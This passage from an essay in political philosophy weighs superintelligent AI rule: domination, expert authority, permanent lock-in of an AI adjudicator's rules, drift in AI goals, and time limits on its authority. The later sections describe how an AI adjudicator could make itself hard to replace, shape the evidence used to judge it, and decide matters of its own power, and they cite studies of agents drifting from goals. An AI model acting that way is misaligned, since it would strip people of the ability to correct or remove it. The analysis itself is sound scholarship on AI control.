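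The AI might instead ask people what they want and do as they say. Sparrow replies that citizens control a government partly because they could overthrow it if it stopped listening. They couldn't overthrow a superintelligence, so it would go on listening only as long as it wanted to. Its designers might try to make it incapable of wanting anything else, but Sparrow doubts they could. He also questions whether a system whose desires were fixed in this way would be a genuine agent.

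Pettit's test for domination is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. The nurse claiming a share of the world's wealth would probably fail it, because even if she had every reason to think the AI was kind, she would still be careful about criticising it.

### Whether the argument also counts against God

Luck doubts Sparrow's conclusion and tests the third premise by putting God in place of the AI. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne infers from these attributes that God is perfectly good. If Sparrow is right, it seems that people shouldn't want God to exist either.

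Luck looks for a difference between God and a benevolent AI that would exempt God from the objection to AI rule, and doesn't find one. God's goodness doesn't help, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. God might consult people before acting, but they couldn't remove him if he ignored them, and they couldn't face him as equals. Luck uses the comparison against Sparrow only on the question of agency. A perfectly good God can't have wicked desires, yet theists don't usually conclude that he isn't an agent, so an AI that couldn't want to harm people might be an agent too.

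Someone who hopes that God exists therefore has to give up one of the premises. Luck suggests replacing the first with the view that people should want to be free, but not so free that nobody could ever dominate them for the right reasons. He calls this optimal freedom.

To support this claim, Luck imagines that humanity becomes decadent and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. In one version, a friendly AI can't act against humanity's interests, so humans destroy or dominate all other intelligent life. In another, the AI stops them. The second AI dominates people, but seems clearly better. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy.

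These examples don't give Luck's argument enough support. The humans in his story were about to dominate the aliens, so an AI that stopped them might reduce domination overall. Police also stop people from attacking their neighbours, and Pettit doesn't object to police whom citizens control. A harder case would be an AI that interfered with someone who threatened nobody. Parents do this to their children, but children grow up and leave. Luck doesn't argue that adults are like children in the relevant way, and he isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone.

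The comparison with God also has less force for people who accept its conclusion, such as an atheist who might say that a universe with an all-powerful ruler would be worse in this respect. The cases also differ because people can choose whether to build the AI. And a theist considers God good by definition, whereas the AI's goodness would depend on whether engineers had built it correctly.

### How much freedom is worth

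Sparrow's argument depends most on the claim that nobody could control a superintelligence. If people could reliably switch it off, its power over them wouldn't be arbitrary in Pettit's sense, and they could welcome it without giving up their freedom. On this view, a limited mandate would be acceptable if people could revoke it in practice and knew when to do so.

If they couldn't, the third premise looks right, and even an AI that only gave advice would dominate people, because it could take over whenever it chose. Objecting only to its rule would then be too weak a response, since its existence alone would make people unfree.

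But the first premise is too weak on its own to support this conclusion. Even if people should want freedom, it doesn't follow that they should want it more than anything else. Someone with a fatal disease might reasonably accept a kind master who could cure her. To show that people should reject a friendly superintelligence altogether, Sparrow must also claim that no benefit it offered would be worth the loss of freedom.

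People are also far from free now. A woman might live with a violent husband, work for a bullying employer and fear a corrupt police force. If an AI protected her from all three, she would have one kinder master instead of several. Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees, so this could be an improvement even by his standard. But she can escape her employer by finding another job, while the AI would have power over everything she did for the rest of her life. The argument from domination gives people a strong reason to avoid such an AI, but other reasons could outweigh it.

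### Why knowing better doesn't make anyone boss

Estlund objects to rule by experts without relying on Pettit. He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone should rule because they know best, and he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), a reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, he explains that the question isn't rhetorical, because some bosses are legitimate, but something other than their knowledge has to make them so.

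A doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so political power needs another justification. Estlund argues that this justification has to be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. This excludes people who are crazy or vicious, such as Nazis, but includes some people who are mistaken. Even if the pope knew God's will, a government couldn't justify coercing atheists by appealing to Catholic doctrine, because an atheist can reasonably doubt that the pope knows. By the same reasoning, even an AI that judged more wisely than anyone in history could have no right to rule people who reasonably doubted its wisdom.

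Critics dispute how much this argument rules out. In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) reports doubts about whether anyone can draw a principled line between qualified and unqualified views. *Estlund on Epistocracy* contends that the argument fails to block every kind of rule by experts. An AI could be an especially difficult case for the argument. If it had correctly predicted every recession and epidemic for fifty years, perhaps only unreasonable people would deny that it knew best about these subjects. People could still reasonably disagree with it about what to do, because forecasts don't determine how much unemployment is worth accepting to save a life.

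According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the political philosopher Jason Brennan thinks uninformed and irrational voters shouldn't be allowed to vote, because their choices are imposed on everyone. This might justify keeping some people from overruling the AI, but it doesn't show that the AI should decide instead. And everyone is uninformed compared with a superintelligence, so a standard strict enough to exclude bad voters could exclude everyone.

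### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz tests an authority's legitimacy by whether obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. This test could justify AI rule without consent or a vote. He also requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding for oneself, which *The Service Conception* calls the independence condition. An AI might choose a woman's husband better than she could, but most people would think she should still choose for herself. They would probably accept the AI's decision about the safe dose of a medicine.

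A benevolent superintelligence could pass this test on many questions. *The Limits of Razian Authority* discusses the legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz's complaint that the test doesn't deny legitimacy to rational, expert dictators. According to the *Minnesota Law Review*'s summary of Raz's *The Problem of Authority*, other critics think that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and the people they rule. Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community could create that bond. An AI that a foreign company built and nobody elected would have neither the people's consent nor membership of their community.

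Viehoff argues that Raz's own approach limits the authority of experts. An expert's authority is supposed to make up for people's poor judgment, so it can't depend on them making an equally difficult judgment. If they can't reliably tell who the expert is, they have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying.

Suppose two AIs give opposite advice, and each claims to be the trustworthy one. One is right 99% of the time and the other 20%, while a citizen relying on herself is right 70% of the time. If she picks an AI at random, she will be right 59.5% of the time, so she would do better to ignore both. Obeying an AI is worthwhile only if she can pick the more reliable one more than about 63% of the time.

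Viehoff thinks that citizens with different values and beliefs normally have reason to trust different experts, or none, so no expert has general authority over all of them. Even if a superintelligence knew more than every other expert about everything, that wouldn't solve the problem, because the citizens would still have to recognise that it knew more.

### A correct verdict that nobody can appeal

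Suppose the adjudicator awards the official 2% of a fund, the figure is correct, and he has no right of appeal.

On Pettit's view, the official is still unfree, since he got the right amount only because the AI chose to give it to him. Estlund gives the example of a tax that takes more from someone than is just. That person may still have to pay it if a democracy passed it after a proper debate that aired and answered their objections. The official received exactly what he deserves, but nobody had to listen to him, so for Estlund the accuracy of the amount wouldn't make it binding.

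Estlund wouldn't necessarily object to the verdict being final. A jury's verdict can bind people even when it is wrong, because trials have some tendency to reach the truth and people can accept them as a way of deciding. A coin toss would be just as fair in one sense, but nobody would think a prisoner should stay in jail because of it. Reasonable people might accept an AI as a better jury on what the official did and when. They seem less likely to all accept its choice between counterfactual contribution and the Shapley value, which can give different shares even when everyone agrees on the facts.

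Raz's approach is much more favourable to the AI. If the official has a duty not to keep more than his fair share, and can't calculate that share himself, then following the verdict helps him do what he already ought to do. He might have to accept it without an appeal, provided he can tell that the AI is reliable. But this argument works only where there is a right answer. If two rules for dividing credit are equally defensible, the AI can't be more reliable than he is about which one is correct. He might still have a reason to accept its choice, because everyone needs the dispute to end, but a vote or a human court could end it too.

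A duty to accept the verdict also does not imply that anyone may enforce it. Estlund and Viehoff both treat these as separate questions. Even if the official would be wrong to keep a house that the AI had awarded to someone else, the AI might have no right to evict him.

If he could appeal, judges who could barely spot the AI's errors would overturn many correct verdicts. A hearing in which the AI answered his objections but kept the final decision would avoid this and provide some of what Estlund wants. It wouldn't satisfy Pettit, who thinks that being able to contest a decision means having some power to change it. Someone who cares only about correct shares should therefore oppose the appeal, but anyone who accepts Pettit's view of freedom should want it even though some people will end up with the wrong amount.

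## How an AI adjudicator could make its rules permanent

An official who can't appeal an AI's verdict can still hope that the regime behind it will end. Rulers die, governments fall, and later governments sometimes compensate people whom earlier ones wronged. An AI adjudicator could remove most of the causes of such changes, and its rules might then last as long as civilisation does.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case for this kind of lock-in in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They say very little about how likely anyone is to build such an institution. Their argument doesn't require superintelligence, only AI that can do everything a person can, at least as well and as cheaply.

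### Why past regimes changed

Invasion has ended many regimes. Hitler promised a thousand-year Reich, but the Allies defeated it after 12 years. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime without fighting it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat, because there would be no foreign countries.

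Rulers also die, and their successors have different ideas. Caplan thinks this was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. An AI doesn't age, and no assassin could kill one that had copies all over the world. Better medicine might let human rulers live indefinitely too. But Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people didn't age.

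Rebellions usually need help from soldiers or officials, and a ruler with a loyal automated army needs neither. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill also expects most future beings to be AIs, and their makers can choose what the AIs want. A future dictator's subjects might therefore sincerely support him, in which case he wouldn't need to spy on them.

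New technologies have also changed values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Technology would stop changing values in this way once people had invented everything important. A ruler who was already dominant might be secure before then, because a new invention is unlikely to help a powerless group enough to overtake him.

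MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. If he is right, centuries of upheaval are weak evidence that upheaval will continue.

### Three steps to permanence

A permanent institution would have to preserve its values exactly, carry them out without drifting, and stop anything from disrupting it.

Writing preserves founders' words but not their judgement. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about gene editing, for example. An institution with AGI could store an AI mind that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders, then start a fresh copy whenever a new question came up. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

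Storing the AI's mind is the easy part of making its rules permanent. Suppose that four data centres each hold a copy, that each has a 1% chance of losing its copy in any year, and that robots replace lost copies at the end of the year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all four copies in the same year is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million.

Carrying out the values is harder, because someone has to align the AI and then keep it aligned while it learns. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the alignment problem than a company in a race. It could stick to human-level AI, spend as long as it liked on testing, and ban any competing system. They expect misaligned AI to end up in charge if people fail to solve even this version, so ordinary politics would not return.

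They suggest several ways to limit drift. An AI that handles inheritance claims could return to a tested state after every case. One that needs long experience could have supervisors that have learned less and so had less chance to change. For a major ruling, the institution could run many copies of the original judge, give each the evidence in a different order and compare their answers. If some argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could prevent its AIs from ever reading it. In the extreme case, it could stop all work in philosophy, and an incoherent set of values might survive because nobody examined it.

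The argument assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, which makes disruption easier to prevent. Its loyal AIs could then outnumber everyone else, and it could assign one to watch each person. It would probably need much less surveillance than that, because it would only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival of similar strength, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. Finnveden and colleagues see alien civilisations as the main exception, since an alien army might be stronger than anything from Earth.

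They consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid. They are less sure about drift, because they can't identify and rule out every possible source. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They are especially confident about a million years on Earth, since a society willing to give up all progress could last that long without facing many new questions.

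### What a million years would require

Suppose an institution has the same chance *p* of failing every year. For an even chance of lasting a million years, it needs

(1 − *p*)^1,000,000 = 0.5

which gives a *p* of about 0.0000007, or 7 in 10 million. An institution with a 1% chance of failing each year has an even chance of lasting only 69 years.

Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation this century. That is about 10 in 10 million a year, which would alone exceed the allowance. But that estimate is for humanity, and AIs don't catch diseases or eat crops. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because dust can block the sun for years, and an AI civilisation with nuclear power could wait for the dust to settle.

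The risk of failure can be higher than this at the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders are likely to stay in power for 10 years, use those years to secure the next 20, and use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in the first 10 years, 5% in the next 20, 2.5% in the next 40, and so on. Their chance of never losing power is then about 81%. Similarly, people might appoint an adjudicator whose position is far from permanent and still never get another good chance to remove it.

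### When copies of the AI vote

An institution could also put each question to several copies of its AI and follow the majority. Suppose each copy errs 10% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong if two copies err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

With five copies, the majority is wrong only 0.86% of the time, and adding more copies would reduce the error further.

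Shared errors limit this gain. Suppose that in 5% of cases, every copy makes the same mistake because of something in its training. The majority is then wrong at least 5% of the time, however many copies vote. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), *N* voters with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair are equivalent to about *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent voters. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand voters are equivalent to about five independent ones.

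Existing models share errors, even across companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

Copies of one adjudicator would have even more in common. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) suggests examining the reasoning behind answers instead of counting them, which helps if someone can follow the reasoning. Voting might still protect an institution against a few copies that had drifted at random, but it would not correct a flaw in the original, because exact copies would all share it.

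### How the first rulings shape later ones

An adjudicator could change the distant future even if its rules didn't last. MacAskill writes about path-dependence as well as lock-in because an early event can keep affecting outcomes even as laws and rulers change.

MacAskill's clearest example is the ownership of space. He thinks star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever gets one can keep it indefinitely. Some owners would sell or give theirs away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. That would hold whether people claimed star systems by arriving first, bought them at auction or received them from an AI judge. He warns that even a principled procedure could be misguided.

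Such decisions could come soon after superintelligence. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes small spacecraft carrying an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, sending ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's energy output. If the adjudicator later found that it had misjudged a claim to a galaxy, it could radio a correction but might be unable to make the settlers obey.

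Rulings on merit could reinforce themselves more subtly. Suppose the safety researcher and the official who delayed the launch each deserve half of a fund, but the adjudicator gives the researcher 60% and the official 40%. It later divides new wealth according to what each has contributed since. People with more computers and materials can usually contribute more, so suppose that contributions are proportional to what people already own. The researcher then gets 60% of the new wealth in every round, even though the AI makes no further mistakes. If it had given the official nothing at first, he would have had nothing to contribute with, and his record would seem to confirm that he was no use.

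The adjudicator could correct for this by asking what each person did with what they had. But that would require a different rule, and people who had done well under the old one would have a reason to fight the change and more money to do so. After 50 years, a correction might also mean taking homes from families who bought them in good faith. A fair judge could reasonably refuse to do that, which would leave the original mistake in place.

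Goldstein and Salib doubt that first owners keep their advantage. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates the world market today. Owners sell resources to people who can use them better, and if an owner hoards something, its price rises and others have more reason to invent a substitute. Democracies can also break up a monopoly, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

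This is good evidence about ordinary markets, but sellers normally get something of similar value in return, so trade may change what the first owners hold more than how rich they are. Rockefeller also lived in a world where owners died, inventors kept finding new products, and a government could overrule him. An immortal owner whose AI had already invented everything would be much harder to overtake. Goldstein and Salib expect specialisation and invention to create gains from trade even after someone owns every galaxy. If invention does continue that long, latecomers have a better chance.

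### Whether learning would change the AI's values

An adjudicator can't avoid learning, because it will face cases that its founders never considered. Suppose they tell it to give every person an equal minimum income. Two centuries later, a woman makes a thousand digital copies of her mind, and all of them apply. The AI has to decide whether they count as one person or many. Either answer could be faithful to the founders, and if they never thought about the question, starting up the original AI wouldn't reveal what they intended. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to distinguish drift from a proper response to new information.

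Experiments with current models give mixed evidence on drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulation in which recent AI agents managed a fictional hedge fund and mostly kept to their goal of maximising profit, even under pressure to abandon it. But when researchers gave them the history of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often continued its drift instead of returning to the goal. A fresh copy of the adjudicator might pick up drift in the same way if it had to read earlier rulings to catch up on recent events.

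The direction of drift may depend on an AI's training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents were much more likely to break an instruction if it went against strongly held values such as security and privacy. An adjudicator might gradually stop applying a cruel rule that its founders gave it, but it might also stop applying a good rule if its training had gone wrong.

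*Drift No More?* (2025) is more encouraging for anyone who wants a stable AI. In its experiments with long conversations, drift levelled off, and simple reminders of the goal reduced it. None of these experiments lasted nearly as long as a human career, let alone a million years, so they can't show whether an institution could control drift for that long.

Institutions with different values might also converge if they keep thinking carefully about morality, since such thinking may eventually lead everyone to similar conclusions. Finnveden and colleagues accept this possibility. If values do converge this way, their claim would apply only to institutions that refused to investigate certain questions. An adjudicator would find such a refusal especially awkward to defend, because people would have appointed it for its superior judgement.

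### Whether rulers would want permanence

Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution they could never change, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. A world dictator could also decide to give up power or think carefully about his values. MacAskill considers careful reflection less likely under a dictator, because a dictator needn't listen to anyone who disagrees with him.

Rulers would have strong reasons to hold on to power. Power helps them protect whatever they care about, and if they leave the future open, people with terrible values might win. They may also need strong protection to survive the transition. If AI squeezes decades of inventions and power struggles into a few years, human rulers could face more upheaval in one year than most now face in a lifetime. Once they had built the surveillance and loyal AI systems to get through it, keeping them for another century might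 cost very little.

Governments could also bind themselves by agreement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes "treaty bots", AIs that two countries could verify and then trust to enforce a treaty. Such a treaty could last indefinitely, even if both countries came to regret it. Goldstein and Salib don't see why the parties would choose this when contracts, elections and laws already offer commitments of many strengths and lengths. Their objection seems right for most agreements, but it is less convincing where each side thinks the other would attack as soon as an ordinary treaty lapsed.

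Lock-in becomes more likely over time, even if most rulers don't want it. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that whoever is in power makes the rules permanent. Over 300 years, the chance that someone does so is about 95%. People who want to keep the rules open to change can't just rely on each new government to be restrained.

### Stability that protects democracy

Some stability is worth having, because people might want to guarantee certain rights forever or permanently prevent the use of weapons that could end civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those from approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. For example, it could make revolutions impossible while still letting citizens change the system in elections.

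One reason to keep elections in particular, according to Goldstein and Salib, is that voters can notice that things are going badly and vote the government out without knowing which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib think this ability becomes more valuable as the future gets harder to predict and bad policies get easier to entrench.

An adjudicator that permanently protected people's right to revise its rules would be much safer than one that made the rules themselves permanent. If it had divided the fund wrongly, later voters could divide it again. But an AI strong enough to defeat any coup could also defeat the voters, and it would have to decide which changes counted as democratic. Suppose 70% of voters back a law that takes away everyone's right to challenge the adjudicator. The AI could treat the law as the will of the people or as an attack on their freedom, but either way it would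 be ruling on its own power.

### Time limits and delayed allocation

People could instead give the adjudicator's authority an expiry date. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people reauthorise them, perhaps after 20 years. He presents this as one of many ideas that need more research. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

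Calendar time may be the wrong measure for limiting an AI adjudicator's term. If the AI thinks a thousand times faster than people, a 20-year term gives it 20,000 years' worth of thinking. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. But the AI would do 20 years' worth of human-speed thinking in about a week, and no parliament could seriously reconsider the whole arrangement every week. People would probably need both a calendar limit and some way to slow the AI down.

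Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, is an encouraging precedent. Its members began with interim agreements. After five years they started negotiating permanent ones, which came into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But Intelsat had no army, and its members had other ways to send messages.

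An AI adjudicator could make itself much harder to replace during its first term. It might settle so many claims that nobody else understood the system, or influence the evidence people used to judge it. If a government had already dismissed its clerks, members of parliament might renew the AI's mandate because benefit payments would otherwise stop. A vote on renewal is a real choice only if people keep a working alternative ready, which costs money every year and looks wasteful as long as the AI does well.

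Delaying the division of resources avoids some of these problems, because there is no allocation to reverse later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests an international agreement not to send settlers beyond the solar system for a time, or without widespread approval. *How to Make the Future Better* adds that restrictions could begin only when they became necessary, for example once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. An ordinary space treaty could also include a clause requiring international consent for any claim beyond the solar system. Such a clause might attract little opposition while the subject still sounds like science fiction. It could also last, since the Outer Space Treaty has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years.

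The adjudicator might then release resources gradually. If people realised that its rule was wrong after it had given out 1% of all reachable galaxies, they could still divide the other 99% differently. But that 1% would be vastly more than anyone owns today, and its owners might be able to take the rest. The first release would have to be small enough that nobody could use it to dominate the others.

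Goldstein and Salib worry that a long delay would be illiberal. An economy that grows by 3% a year is about 370 times larger after 200 years, so two centuries of reflection would either require a ban on normal growth or happen in a world that was changing enormously anyway. They would rather give people clear property rights in medium-sized pieces of space, even to whoever arrives first, and let trade improve the result. This would encourage people to use the resources, but it would also make the first distribution matter a great deal if MacAskill is right about how easily owners could defend their holdings. A ban that covered only distant stars and allowed growth on Earth seems a better compromise than either side's simplest proposal.

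### Who would enforce the limits

A time limit works only if somebody can make the adjudicator stop. If the AI commands the police, people have to rely on its willingness to step down. If human officials enforce the limit, some of them may owe their wealth to its rulings and so have a reason to keep it in place. A second AI could remove the first on the expiry date, but it would have to be stronger and stay loyal for longer, and people would then need a way to remove the second AI.

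Several governments could each control something the adjudicator needed, such as electricity or replacement chips, and supply it only after a vote to renew. The adjudicator's authority would then lapse by default, and one captured government couldn't extend it. This would work only while the AI depended on those supplies. An agreement to delay settling space has a similar weakness. The Sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country that broke the agreement could soon become stronger than all the countries that kept it.

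The limits therefore have to be in place before anyone is powerful enough to ignore them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rivals have the best reason to share power while none of them knows who will win. The country that builds superintelligence first would no longer have that reason.

Goldstein and Salib describe an arrangement that needs less enforcement, in which an AI could publish its conclusions and argue for them like anyone else but would have no special power to put them into effect. The adjudicator's list of shares would then bind nobody until a legislature adopted it, and a later legislature could change it. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure such an AI would achieve much, because it might fail to convince people of conclusions very different from what they already believe. The official could wait years for his share while people argued, but he would still have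 a chance to persuade them.
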